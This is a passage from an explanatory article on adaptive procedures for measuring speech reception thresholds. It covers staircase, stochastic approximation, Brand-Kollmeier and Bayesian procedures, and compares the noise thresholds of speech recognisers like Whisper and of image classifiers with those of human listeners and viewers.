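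Nilsson and colleagues measured the HINT's precision by giving 18 people with normal hearing several different lists. The 95% confidence interval was ±2.98 dB in quiet and ±2.41 dB in noise, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 dB in noise. Ten independent trials placed exactly at the threshold would give a standard error of 1.05 dB if the slope were 0.15 per dB, so a better rule for choosing levels could improve the HINT only slightly. Most of the uncertainty comes from having just ten right-or-wrong answers, and a narrower interval requires more sentences or more information from each one.

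Whole-sentence scoring also excludes some patients. In simulations by Dingemanse and Goedegebure, a staircase with this rule hardly moved from its starting level for implant users, because their curve for whole sentences was almost flat near 50%. The National Academies describe a modified version that accepts sentences with one to three errors, which extends the test to people who get only about half the sentences right in quiet. They also note that most clinics lack the tools to run and score an adaptive test quickly, and that the HINT is no longer on sale.

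### Counting words instead of sentences

A listener who repeats four of five words correctly is probably closer to the threshold than one who repeats all five. Whole-sentence scoring ignores this, since it treats four words and no words alike as an error. Word scoring uses the difference to decide how far the level should move:

next SNR = current SNR + a × (target − share of words right)

Methods of this kind, called stochastic approximation, find where a curve crosses a target value when each measurement contains random error. The simple staircase is a special case in which the share of correct words is always 0 or 1. With a target of 0.5 and a = 4 dB, the SNR falls by 2 dB after a completely correct sentence, rises by 2 dB after a completely wrong one, and stays the same if half of the words are right.

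Researchers use several versions of the rule. *On the Feasibility of Using Behavioral Listening Effort Test Methods*, a study with implant users, kept *a* at 4 dB for 26 sentences and averaged the levels for sentences 5 through 27, although the 27th was not played. *Speech Reception Threshold Estimation via EEG‐Based Continuous Speech Envelope Reconstruction*, which used Danish HINT sentences, set *a* at 8 dB for the first four sentences and 4 dB for the other 36.

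Because context links the words, Dingemanse and Goedegebure count a typical sentence as only about two independent words. Even so, word scoring helps considerably. They simulated 2,000 runs in each condition and compared four versions of stochastic approximation with clinical procedures:

| Listeners | Procedure | Sentences | Standard deviation of the SRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hearing, real | HINT, whole-sentence scoring | 10 | about 1.2 dB |
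| Normal hearing, simulated | Staircase, whole-sentence scoring | 26 | 0.92 dB |
| Normal hearing, simulated | Stochastic approximation, word scoring | 26 | 0.55 to 0.58 dB |
| Implant users, simulated | Stochastic approximation, word scoring | 26 | 1.65 to 1.77 dB |

A tester would need about 2.5 times as many sentences to reach 0.58 dB with whole-sentence scoring. The figures for word scoring are also close to the best possible, because searching for the right level adds very little error. If the tester knew the threshold in advance and played every sentence at that level, the standard deviation would still be 0.53 dB for listeners with normal hearing and 1.52 dB for implant users.

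The simulation appears realistic for people with normal hearing. In an earlier experiment with 16 such listeners, the differences between adaptive estimates and thresholds fitted to fixed-level scores had a standard deviation of 0.55 dB, compared with 0.58 dB in the simulation. Implant users' thresholds are still hard to measure precisely, mainly because their curves are shallower. After 26 sentences, the standard deviation is 1.7 dB, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.3 dB.

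### The Brand and Kollmeier procedure

Tests with five-word matrix sentences commonly use a procedure that Brand and Kollmeier published in 2002. It divides the gap between the score and the target by an assumed slope:

change in SNR = −f × (share right − target) / slope

If the curve were a straight line, a score 30 points above the target at a slope of 15 points per dB would mean the level was 2 dB too high, and the formula would correct the error in one move. But the score on a single sentence is a noisy measurement, so the factor f makes the moves smaller as the test goes on. It starts at 1.5 and is divided by 1.41 at each reversal, down to a minimum of 0.1.

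With a target of 50% and the assumed slope of 0.15 per dB, the changes are:

| Words right | Change with f = 1 | First move, f = 1.5 | After four reversals, f = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | −3.3 dB | −5.0 dB | −1.3 dB |
| 4 of 5 | −2.0 dB | −3.0 dB | −0.8 dB |
| 3 of 5 | −0.7 dB | −1.0 dB | −0.3 dB |
| 2 of 5 | +0.7 dB | +1.0 dB | +0.3 dB |
| 1 of 5 | +2.0 dB | +3.0 dB | +0.8 dB |
| 0 of 5 | +3.3 dB | +5.0 dB | +1.3 dB |

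The threshold is estimated either by fitting a curve to all the answers or, as the manual of the German matrix test recommends, by averaging the levels from sentence 12 onwards. Brand and Kollmeier also described a version that mixes two tracks in one list, one aimed at about 20% correct and one at about 80%, and estimates the curve's slope from the distance between their levels. *Speech Recognition and Listening Effort in Cochlear Implant Recipients and Normal-Hearing Listeners* used this version with 30 sentences and targets of 19% and 81%.

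### What happens when the assumed slope is wrong?

A slope of 0.15 per dB suits people with normal hearing listening to matrix sentences. Dingemanse and Goedegebure measured an average slope of 0.064 per dB in implant users. For these users, a score 30 points above the target means the level is about 4.7 dB too high, but the formula (with f = 1) lowers it by only 2 dB.

*Optimised adaptive procedures and analysis methods for conducting speech-in-noise tests* (Herbert, Keller and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the fixed slope for this reason. The paper also objects that the steps shrink with every reversal, however erratic the answers are, so a run can get stuck far from the threshold. At the minimum factor of 0.1, a perfect sentence lowers the level by only a third of a decibel, so a listener stuck 6 dB too high would need to repeat 18 sentences perfectly to get back. The current software for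 the German test assumes a slope of 0.1 per dB and keeps the factor at or above 0.25, which reduces the number of sentences needed to five.

Herbert and colleagues tested both versions and five other procedures on 1,000 simulated listeners. The listeners' slopes ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 per dB, their guess rates from 0 to 10% and their lapse rates from 0 to 20%. Each listener took tests of 10, 20, 30 and 50 sentences with targets of 50% and 75% correct, three times each.

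The criticism mattered little for the 50% target. Most procedures came within 0.75 dB of the true threshold after 20 sentences, and the current clinical software was among the most accurate. The average error was about 1 dB after ten sentences, and using more than 20 improved accuracy only slightly.

The procedures did worse at the 75% target. Even the best had an average error of about 1.5 dB after 20 sentences, and both versions of the Brand and Kollmeier procedure gave thresholds that were too high. The original version played 28% of its sentences at levels where the listener could understand more than 85% of the words. The formula helps explain this. At the start of the test, missing a whole sentence through inattention raises the level by 7.5 dB, while getting one fully right lowers it by only 2.5 dB. The steps then shrink as the test goes on, which makes it hard to bring the level back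 down.

Simulations by Dingemanse and Goedegebure suggest that the shrinking steps can make estimates more variable for implant users even when the slope is right. They gave the formula the average slope of each simulated group, and its estimates for implant users still varied more than those from their own four methods. For people with normal hearing, it did nearly as well as those methods. But they used the last level as the estimate, instead of the fitted curve that Brand and Kollmeier recommended, so the comparison may understate how well the original procedure works.

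### Bayesian procedures

A staircase sets the next test level from the latest answer or the last few, while a Bayesian procedure uses all the answers so far. The Bayesian procedure assigns a probability to each possible threshold and updates these probabilities after every trial.

The tester begins with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible threshold before the test. Suppose the only candidates are −11, −9, −7, −5 and −3 dB, all equally likely, and the slope is known to be 0.15 per dB. The listener hears a sentence at −7 dB and repeats it correctly. Someone with a threshold of −11 dB would do this 92% of the time, and someone with a threshold of −3 dB only 8%. The tester uses Bayes' rule to multiply each prior probability by the probability of a correct answer under that threshold, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The average threshold, weighted by these updated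 probabilities, is −8.8 dB, so the tester plays the next sentence at −9 dB, the nearest candidate. The listener gets this one wrong.

| Possible threshold | −11 dB | −9 dB | −7 dB | −5 dB | −3 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After a right answer at −7 dB | 37% | 31% | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| After a wrong answer at −9 dB | 17% | 30% | 30% | 17% | 6% |

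After two sentences, the thresholds at the ends are already less likely than those at −9 and −7 dB. Real procedures use a much finer grid, and most also treat the slope as unknown. Multiplying the probabilities assumes, as a maximum-likelihood fit does, that the answers are independent given the threshold.

Bayesian procedures differ mainly in how they choose the next level. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli introduced in 1983, assumes a fixed slope and plays the next trial at the most probable threshold. The Psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates the threshold and slope together. For each possible next level, it calculates how probable each combination of threshold and slope would be after a right answer and after a wrong one, then picks the level expected to leave the least uncertainty.

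Entropy measures uncertainty. It is highest when all candidates are equally likely and zero when one is certain. In the example above, the entropy before the test is 2.32 bits. A first sentence at −7 dB reduces it by 0.32 bits on average. A sentence at +3 dB reduces it by less than 0.01 bits, because a listener with any of the five thresholds would almost certainly repeat it correctly.

Watson's QUEST+ (2017) applies the same idea to more parameters, including the guess and lapse rates. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain*, which also chooses levels by expected entropy, reports that a threshold estimate accurate to 2 dB takes about 30 trials, while a comparable slope estimate takes about 500.

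In the simulations by Herbert and colleagues, Bayesian procedures had no clear advantage at the 50% target but were better at 75%, where the best came within about 1 dB of the true threshold after 30 sentences. Those that aimed to measure the whole curve also estimated its slope much better. Bayesian procedures use every answer to choose the next level, so one careless mistake affects it less. But most require the tester to specify the possible thresholds and slopes in advance, and the estimate may be poor for a listener outside those ranges.

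### BPACE, a Bayesian test with real listeners

Schmid and two colleagues designed BPACE, a Bayesian procedure for the German matrix test, to make testing less tiring. As Schmid describes it, the procedure considers 140 possible thresholds, 40 slopes and 40 lapse rates, or 224,000 combinations. After each sentence, it updates their probabilities and finds the levels that would be most informative about each of the three parameters. It then plays the next sentence at an easier one of these levels if the listener got less than half the words right, and at a harder one otherwise. BPACE leaves out the most difficult level, which would help measure the slope but might discourage the listener. It can also stop early, once there is a 95% probability that the threshold lies within a 2 dB range.

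Twenty implant users and 20 people with normal hearing took two tests with BPACE and two with the usual staircase for this material. Half started with each procedure, and the researchers did not tell them which was which. The staircase always used 30 sentences. Schmid took the BPACE threshold at the point where the test could have stopped, which was after 21.5 sentences on average.

| | Staircase | BPACE |
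|---|---|---|
| Mean SRT, normal hearing | −6.6 dB | −6.6 dB |
| Mean SRT, implant users | −1.3 dB | −1.4 dB |
| Pairs of tests that agreed within 1.1 dB | 33 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Listening effort, from 0 to 10 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Average duration | 4.8 minutes | 3.1 minutes with early stopping |

BPACE was thus about as accurate with fewer sentences. Its effort rating was also lower, although its sentences were only slightly easier. Listeners got 60 to 63% of the words right with BPACE, compared with 52 to 54% with the staircase. Schmid suggests that an easier sentence after a hard one gives most people enough relief. The ratings refer to full lists of 30 sentences, so they do not simply reflect a shorter test.

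The procedure saved time mainly for people with normal hearing. Implant users with shallow curves often needed all 30 sentences. Across both groups, the procedure's uncertainty estimate flagged five of the seven pairs of BPACE tests that disagreed by more than 1.1 dB, a warning the staircase procedure doesn't give.

### ALINE, a neural network that chooses the levels

Calculating the best next level takes time, especially when there are many parameters. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this delay by training a neural network in advance on many simulated experiments. The network learns to estimate the parameters from the answers so far and to choose the next stimulus, and it is rewarded for choices that make its estimates more accurate. In a real test, it needs only one quick calculation per trial.

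Huang and colleagues compared ALINE with QUEST+ and Psi-marginal, a version of Psi that can concentrate on selected parameters. All three estimated the threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate of simulated observers. When the goal was the threshold and slope, ALINE was about as accurate as the other two and chose stimuli close to the estimated threshold. When the goal was the guess and lapse rates, it chose extreme stimuli, where an error is more likely to be a slip than a failure to perceive. In that case, ALINE and Psi-marginal were clearly more accurate than QUEST+, which targets all four parameters at once and uses most of its trials on the threshold and slope.

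ALINE was also ten times as fast as both alternatives. This matters little in a clinic, because playing and scoring each sentence already takes several seconds (about nine in the BPACE study). ALINE's network must be retrained whenever the prior changes, and it may be less accurate if real observers behave very differently from the simulated ones. Huang and colleagues did not test it on human listeners in this comparison.

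## How well do speech recognisers do on hearing tests made for people?

The best speech recognisers now transcribe English in noise about as accurately as people with normal hearing or a mild hearing loss, and in some experiments more accurately. They do worse in reverberant rooms, and the most widely tested one does worse in German. Only a handful of studies report a 50% threshold. Most play the same recordings to people and machines at a few fixed signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) and compare the scores.

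### Word error rate and word accuracy

Clinical testers count correct words, but engineers usually count errors. A program lines up the recogniser's transcript with the correct text and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. With S substituted words, D deleted words, I inserted words and N words in the correct text, the word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

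Word accuracy is 1 − WER. If C words are correct, it equals (C − I)/N.

Suppose a recogniser turns "The airport was closed because of the bad weather" into "The port was closed because of the very bad weather." Eight of the nine words are right, so a clinical tester who counts every word would give it 89%. Its word accuracy is 78%, because that measure also counts the extra "very" as an error. If a recogniser inserts many words in noise, its threshold will look worse when defined as 50% word accuracy than when defined as 50% of words correct.

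Smaller scoring choices also affect the results. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared seven recognisers, two of which write no punctuation. Those two lost about 10 percentage points when punctuation counted towards the score. Using each recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording as the "correct" text raised scores by roughly 2 points.

### Machines in the 1990s

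Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reviewed comparisons on six collections of recorded speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people. In one comparison, which used newspaper sentences in car noise at an SNR of 10 dB, people got about 1% of the words wrong and the machine got 12.8% wrong, even after adapting to samples of the noise. Without that adaptation, machine error rates were above 40%.

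The difference was starker for single spoken digits. At 0 dB SNR, two listeners had error rates below 1%. The recognisers' error rate was about 2% in quiet, but at 0 dB it rose to 40% with the best noise adaptation and almost 100% without it. The best machine was therefore not far from its 50% threshold at an SNR that hardly affected the listeners. We can't calculate the gap in decibels from these figures, because nobody made the noise loud enough to find the listeners' threshold.

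### QuickSIN as a test for recognisers

In 2024 Slaney and Fitzgerald proposed that engineers use QuickSIN, the six-sentence test described earlier, to measure recognisers. A QuickSIN score would place a recogniser on a scale that audiologists already use for people.

Recognisers trained on millions of hours of data scored "anywhere from normal to mildly impaired" compared with human listeners, according to Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise*. On the usual clinical scale, a listener needs to get about 23 of the 30 keywords right for a normal result and about 19 for a mild loss. A recogniser at the bottom of the normal range would get half the keywords right at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, and one at the bottom of the mild range would need 9 dB.

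The label "mildly impaired" describes a score without identifying its cause, and it doesn't cleanly separate people with hearing loss from people without it. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the best score came from someone with hearing loss. The average SNR loss of older adults with hearing loss was only 0.9 dB higher than that of adults with normal hearing, and the difference was not statistically significant.

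Errors in easy conditions count against a recogniser as they do against a person. A recogniser that misses two of the 20 keywords in the four easiest sentences, because of unusual words or the talker's accent, loses 2 dB of the 3 dB allowed for a normal result.

An engineer can run all 12 QuickSIN lists on a recogniser, which doesn't tire as a human listener would. If a recogniser's scores varied from list to list as much as those of people with hearing loss, and the variations were independent, averaging 12 lists would narrow the 95% confidence interval from ±2.7 dB for one list to about ±0.8 dB. But QuickSIN's sentences have been in use for over 20 years and could be in a model's training data. In August 2026 the voice-technology company Hume AI tested 11 open recognisers for signs that they had learned test material, and found that several of the highest-scoring ones reproduced benchmark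 text. Matrix sentences are less exposed to this problem because they have five positions with ten possible words each, which gives 100,000 different sentences.

*Performance Analysis of Speech Recognition Models in Automated Scoring* used recognisers for a different purpose in this test, to mark the spoken answers of 23 adults with hearing loss. The recognisers processed the patients' replies, not the noisy test sentences, so their accuracy does not indicate their own noise thresholds.

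### Thresholds for Whisper

Most recent comparisons include Whisper, a family of recognisers from OpenAI. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, compared it with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The four services that used only human transcribers had a word error rate a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth, where people worked with computer assistance, had a rate 1.15 percentage points lower. Whisper was therefore nearly as accurate as people on ordinary recordings, but the experimenters did not vary the noise, so the comparison gives no threshold.

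Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, tested Whisper models of several sizes on sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing problems. They based the speech reception threshold (SRT) on word scores. For unpredictable US-English matrix sentences with no spatial effects, the largest model's threshold was in the range of a mild hearing impairment.

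German speech raised the threshold by 4.9 dB, about as much as the difference Stronks and colleagues found between people with typical hearing and cochlear-implant users on digit triplets. A single figure for Whisper's threshold would therefore be misleading without the language it was measured in.

Hoffner and colleagues also simulated different rooms, with reverberation and noise from a particular place, but only for German speech. In reverberant rooms, the gap between the model and people with normal hearing reached at least 5.9 dB. Language could explain part of this gap, so they used the 4.9 dB difference to estimate how the model would do in English.

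Suppose the model needs an SNR 3 dB higher than people do (an invented figure) for German speech in an anechoic (echo-free) scene. If German accounts for 4.9 dB of the model's threshold, then in English the model should need 1.9 dB less than people. Hoffner and colleagues use this reasoning to arrive at better-than-normal performance for US English in anechoic conditions. The same subtraction would leave a gap of about 1 dB in a reverberant room where the German gap was 5.9 dB.

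The estimate is much weaker evidence than the measurements. It assumes that German worsens the model's threshold by the same number of decibels in every scene. When Hoffner and colleagues tested the model on US-English sentences without spatial effects, it was mildly impaired, not better than normal.

An earlier study, *Comparing human and automatic speech recognition in simple and complex acoustic scenes* (2018), found that a deep neural network recogniser did as well as people on simple material. Both recognised 50% of words at a signal-to-noise ratio of about −7 to −8 dB. The speech was single-channel and used a small vocabulary, and the noise was either speech-shaped (steady noise with the same average spectrum as speech) or a babble of several talkers.

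The 2018 system's small vocabulary is a likely reason that it matched people when the largest Whisper model, trained on far more speech, did not. A recogniser built for a short list of words only has to pick the one that best fits the sound. Whisper has to pick from every word it can write, and the patterns it has learned about which words usually follow one another are of little use for a sentence like "Lucas buys ten red bicycles."

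The 2018 recogniser fell about 12 dB behind in scenes with diffuse noise and moving talkers. To find out why, the experimenters gave it information it would normally have to work out, such as the talkers' true positions. They attributed 2.1 dB of the gap to errors in locating the talker and 3.2 dB to missing spectral information, which affects the pitch cues that help tell a man's voice from a woman's. If these effects are additive, they explain 5.3 dB, less than half of the gap.

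No thresholds of this kind seem to have appeared for recognisers released in 2026. *Spatial Speech Perception Systems* (2026), a survey, gives rough lower limits for using two Whisper models, −5 dB for a small English-only model and −10 dB for the next size up. These limits don't correspond to a stated share of words right, so they aren't thresholds of this kind.

### Comparisons at fixed noise levels

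In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared native British English listeners with two sizes of Whisper and with wav2vec 2.0, an older recogniser from Meta. They used speech-shaped noise and recorded pub noise at several SNRs, and talkers with and without face masks. The larger Whisper model did better than the listeners in most conditions but only matched them in pub noise. The other two systems did worse than the listeners.

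Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, gave four recognisers English sentences spoken by non-native speakers. Only Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, adds that Whisper did this only at favourable SNRs.

Accuracy depends heavily on the talker. *Large-scale assessment of speech intelligibility* (Kim, Goldrick and Bradlow) describes a related database in which ten listeners transcribed 120 Hearing in Noise Test sentences from each of 139 talkers. Average accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 92.7% for second-language talkers and from 69.9% to 94.8% for native ones. The sentences were presented in quiet and at seven SNRs from −4 to +8 dB, which would be enough to fit a human threshold for many of the talkers. But every listener went from the hardest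 level to the easiest, so practice with the talker's voice would make the fitted curve too steep.

De Oliveira and colleagues studied speech enhancement software, which tries to remove noise from recordings. They asked 20 people from diverse backgrounds to transcribe 30 recordings, mixed with noise at SNRs from −2.5 to 10 dB, and gave the same recordings to the seven recognisers. This table shows the average word accuracy for some of them. The last column is for the enhancement method that gave listeners the best scores.

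| | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, then enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Whisper Base, English-only | 97.0% | 85.9% | 82.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% |

On clean speech, all the recognisers are within 4 points of each other. In noise they are as much as 37 points apart, so a score on clean recordings is a very poor guide to noise tolerance. Parakeet, with 600 million parameters, does slightly better in noise than the larger Whisper model, so size alone doesn't explain the ranking. Enhancement improved transcripts by the two older systems but worsened those by people, Parakeet and Whisper. De Oliveira and colleagues think the newer systems did worse with enhancement because their training data includes noisy speech but few recordings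 with the artefacts that enhancement leaves.

Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia, was 9.4 percentage points more accurate than people on the noisy recordings. Some of that difference comes from the task. Each recording lasted 11 seconds on average and contained several loosely connected sentences, so listeners had to remember and type a lot of text, although they could pause and replay it. Even on clean speech, their error rate was 4.9%. But noise raised their error rate by a further 9.5 points and Parakeet's by only 2, so typing and memory can't explain the whole difference.

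These scores are also averages over a 12.5 dB range in which people and the better recognisers mostly stayed far above 50%, so the machines could rank differently by threshold. The table doesn't show whether Parakeet's accuracy would fall slowly at lower SNRs or drop sharply just below −2.5 dB.

The use of ordinary sentences may explain why the largest Whisper models did better than people here but worse in the matrix test. In ordinary sentences, a recogniser can predict words covered by noise from their context. De Oliveira and colleagues regard this as a drawback when an engineer wants to know how much of the sound survived, because a correct prediction hides the damage. Human listeners use context too, but Whisper and Parakeet may benefit from it more.

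### An Arabic test that reaches the threshold

Aldholmi tested Whisper and TurboScribe, a commercial transcription service, on 40 Arabic sentences in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners were 20 people with normal hearing and sight, 10 blind people with normal hearing and 10 hearing-aid users, who took their aids off for the test. Aldholmi let the listeners replay each sentence as often as they liked because the recognisers had the full recording.

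| Word accuracy | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Normal hearing and sight | 95% | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| Whisper | 94% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| TurboScribe | 92% | 82% | 65% | 50% |
| Hearing-impaired listeners | 80% | 65% | 45% | 25% |

Aldholmi doesn't calculate thresholds, but they can be estimated roughly from the scores. TurboScribe scores 50% at −10 dB. Linear interpolation between the two nearest scores gives a threshold of about −2.5 dB for the hearing-impaired group. Whisper and the other two groups of listeners score above 50% even at the hardest level, so their thresholds are below −10 dB.

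In the table, Whisper stays within 5 points of the people with normal hearing and sight at every noise level, and far above the hearing-impaired group. The difference between the recognisers and the people with normal hearing and sight was also not statistically significant. These results seem to contradict Aldholmi's conclusion that the recognisers' decline in heavy noise resembles that of hearing-impaired listeners.

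Aldholmi reports that Whisper's error rate at −10 dB was 45% overall, but 25% for commands and 20% for questions. These figures can't all be right, because each type made up half of the sentences. The thresholds also can't be compared with clinical ones, because the listeners replayed sentences, whereas people taking clinical tests hear each one once.

### Looping and invented text

In heavy noise, some recognisers write words that nobody said, an error called hallucination. One form of this is looping, in which the recogniser repeats a word or phrase over and over. Whisper is prone to both because it predicts each piece of text partly from the text it has already written, so it can continue a plausible sentence with little support from the sound.

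In tests by de Oliveira and colleagues, looping lowered Whisper's word accuracy on some recordings to as low as −2061%. Accuracy is negative when inserted words outnumber correct ones. At −2061%, the transcript of a 20-word recording would contain more than 400 inserted words.

One such recording can distort an average. If nine recordings score 90% and the tenth scores −2061%, the mean is −125%. De Oliveira and colleagues therefore counted every negative score as zero, which in this example gives a mean of 81%. Across individual recordings, this correction raised the correlation between the scores of the English-only Whisper Base and those of the listeners from 0.32 to 0.82. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest the median as an alternative, or an error measure that can't exceed 100%.

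An adaptive test would be even more vulnerable to such scores. Under the Brand and Kollmeier formula, with a slope of 0.15 per dB and f = 1, a score of −2061% would raise the SNR by about 141 dB in one step. Counting only the correct words avoids this, but then invented text, however long, doesn't lower a recogniser's score.

Speech recognisers and people make different mistakes. In Aldholmi's experiment, listeners with normal hearing and sight left out 19% of the words and inserted 6%, while Whisper left out 7% and inserted 19%. The University of Zurich, where Chodroff works, describes a similar contrast in the British study. When listeners missed something, they tended to write fragments of sentences. Wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions, and Whisper tended to produce complete, grammatical sentences with wrong information in the gaps. Kim and colleagues also found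 that Whisper's answers differed substantially from people's, especially at low SNRs, even though its accuracy was as good or better.

A person and a recogniser with the same threshold can therefore produce very different transcripts at that level. The person's transcript has visible gaps, but someone reading Whisper's may not notice that half of it is wrong.

### Do recognisers and people find the same speech difficult?

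Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, put several recognisers through a series of standard listening experiments that distort speech in different ways. Some systems behaved like people in some of the tests. But all of them differed from people in how they used three properties of speech:

- spectral invariance, which is roughly the ability to recognise speech when only part of its frequency range is available;
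- temporal fine structure, the rapid fluctuations of the sound wave within each frequency band;
- periodicity, the regular repetition that gives a voice its pitch.

Weerts and colleagues, whose tests predate Whisper, concluded that none of the systems was a good substitute for a human listener, although the newer and more accurate ones tended to resemble people more.

Later results suggest that recognisers are much better at predicting which conditions people find hard than which individual test items. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) compared five recent recognisers with listeners in a test of single speech sounds. The distortion came from software that disguises the speaker's voice, not from added noise. For individual items, each recogniser alone explained 16% to 27% of the variation in listeners' scores, and all five together explained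 34% to 44%. When the researchers averaged over all items in each condition, the combined recognisers explained 98.5%.

De Oliveira and colleagues found closer agreement on noisy and enhanced sentences. Whisper's correlation with people was between 0.82 and 0.87 for individual recordings, and at least 0.97 for averages across the recordings for each enhancement method. Item length may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since averaging over the many words in an 11-second recording removes some chance variation.

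A threshold is an average over items, so two listeners can have the same SRT while getting different sentences wrong. A close match between average scores is therefore no evidence that they hear in the same way.

### Recognisers as simulated listeners

Hearing researchers have also used recognisers to predict a person's SRT without testing the person. They build a recogniser whose threshold should match a human one. The best-known method is FADE, the framework for auditory discrimination experiments, by Schädler and colleagues.

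To use FADE, a researcher mixes matrix sentences with the noise of interest at several SNRs and trains a separate simple recogniser on each set of mixtures, rather than using a ready-made one. Each recogniser then transcribes test sentences at a range of SNRs. The predicted SRT is the lowest SNR at which any recogniser gets half of the words right. To simulate a hearing loss, the researcher first removes the parts of the sound that the person could not hear.

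FADE trains each recogniser on the exact words and type of noise used in the test, so the resulting threshold roughly measures how much usable information the sound contains. Whisper's threshold also depends on how well its general training happens to suit the test.

According to *Interactive spatial speech recognition maps based on simulated speech recognition experiments* (2021), the fixed grammar of matrix sentences lets a researcher use a simple recogniser with a perfect model of the possible sentences, so the result mostly reflects how well the recogniser analyses the sound. The paper used the male-voiced German matrix test to simulate SRTs for different positions in a room. It filtered the sentences to sound as they would at the listener's position and used the sound of the surroundings as the noise. Researchers can check any of the predictions by giving people the same test with the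 same recordings.

Researchers also made early attempts to build one test for both people and machines. Robertson, Brown and colleagues (2010) designed a digit-triplet test in babble in *A speech-in-noise test based on spoken digits*, and used it with one person with normal hearing, one with a hearing loss and a computer model.

More recent work simulates hearing loss by altering the speech and leaves the recogniser unchanged. *Advancing Hearing Assessment* (2025) imitated age-related hearing loss this way and used the sounds a recogniser confused to choose words for a new hearing test. According to the paper, a recogniser doesn't reproduce everything that goes wrong in an impaired ear, such as a reduced ability to separate nearby frequencies.

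*Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* used Whisper in place of human listeners in simulations of cochlear implants. The overall pattern of its results could be compared with human studies, but not the absolute scores, because those studies used different sentences, noise and sound processing, and gave listeners different amounts of practice. The researchers therefore ran Whisper again under conditions similar to those of two published experiments, one with speech-shaped noise and one with two competing talkers.

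## Have thresholds been measured for image, audio-language and text models?

Researchers have measured noise thresholds for several image models and some small neural networks. For audio-language and text models, they have mostly published scores at a few noise levels, so readers have to estimate the threshold from those scores where possible. None of these studies used a staircase or a Bayesian procedure. These adaptive methods shorten tests so that human listeners don't get too tired. Since models don't get tired, researchers usually test every noise level.

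Researchers also use different units for noise in images and text than for noise in sound. For images, they usually report the size of the random changes to the pixels, and for text, they report the share of characters or words they change.

### People and image networks in visual noise

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues tested five people and three early image classifiers, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Each photograph showed one of 16 kinds of object. People saw it for a fifth of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on the right category. The researchers converted the photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 30% and added a random number between −w and w to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They used eight values of w, the noise width, from 0 to 0.9. Each person saw 160 photographs at each width,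 with no repeats.

| | Correct with no noise | Correct at width 0.1 | Width that gives about 46% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

The paper estimates 50% thresholds by drawing a straight line between the two nearest scores, but it shows them as sample pictures rather than numbers. The last column of the table comes from a different analysis. To compare the kinds of mistakes that people and networks make, the researchers looked for widths at which the two groups scored within 5 percentage points of each other. If none of the original eight widths gave a match, they tested more. They therefore chose a few widths based on earlier results, but not with an adaptive procedure.

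These matched widths give a rough comparison in decibels, because noise power is proportional to w² and the contrast of the photographs was the same for people and networks. VGG-16 needed a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) about 20 log₁₀(0.35/0.10) = 10.9 dB higher than people did. The difference was 12.8 dB for GoogLeNet and 15.3 dB for AlexNet.

The gap is limited evidence about image models in general, because these networks had not trained on noisy pictures. In preliminary experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that training on a particular distortion could raise a network above human performance on it. But training on this kind of noise didn't help with random black and white specks. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* that later work found the gap between people and networks on distorted images was shrinking.

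### When every answer is "bottle"

In heavy noise, each network put most photographs in a single category. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of all photographs "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 63% "dog". At widths of 0.6 and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet chose "bottle" almost every time. People still spread their answers across the 16 categories.

This collapse does not show in the overall score. One photograph in 16 shows a bottle, so a network that always answers "bottle" gets 6.25% right, the same score expected from random guessing. On a test of only bottles, it would score 100% even in the heaviest noise, and the test might have no threshold. It would score zero on a test without bottles. A guess rate of one in 16 is therefore correct for such a network only if the test contains equal numbers of each category, as this one did.

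Testers can't easily predict the favoured category. It differed between networks and between kinds of distortion, and it did not simply follow how often each category appeared in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks treat the noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object.

### Starting from each network's best picture

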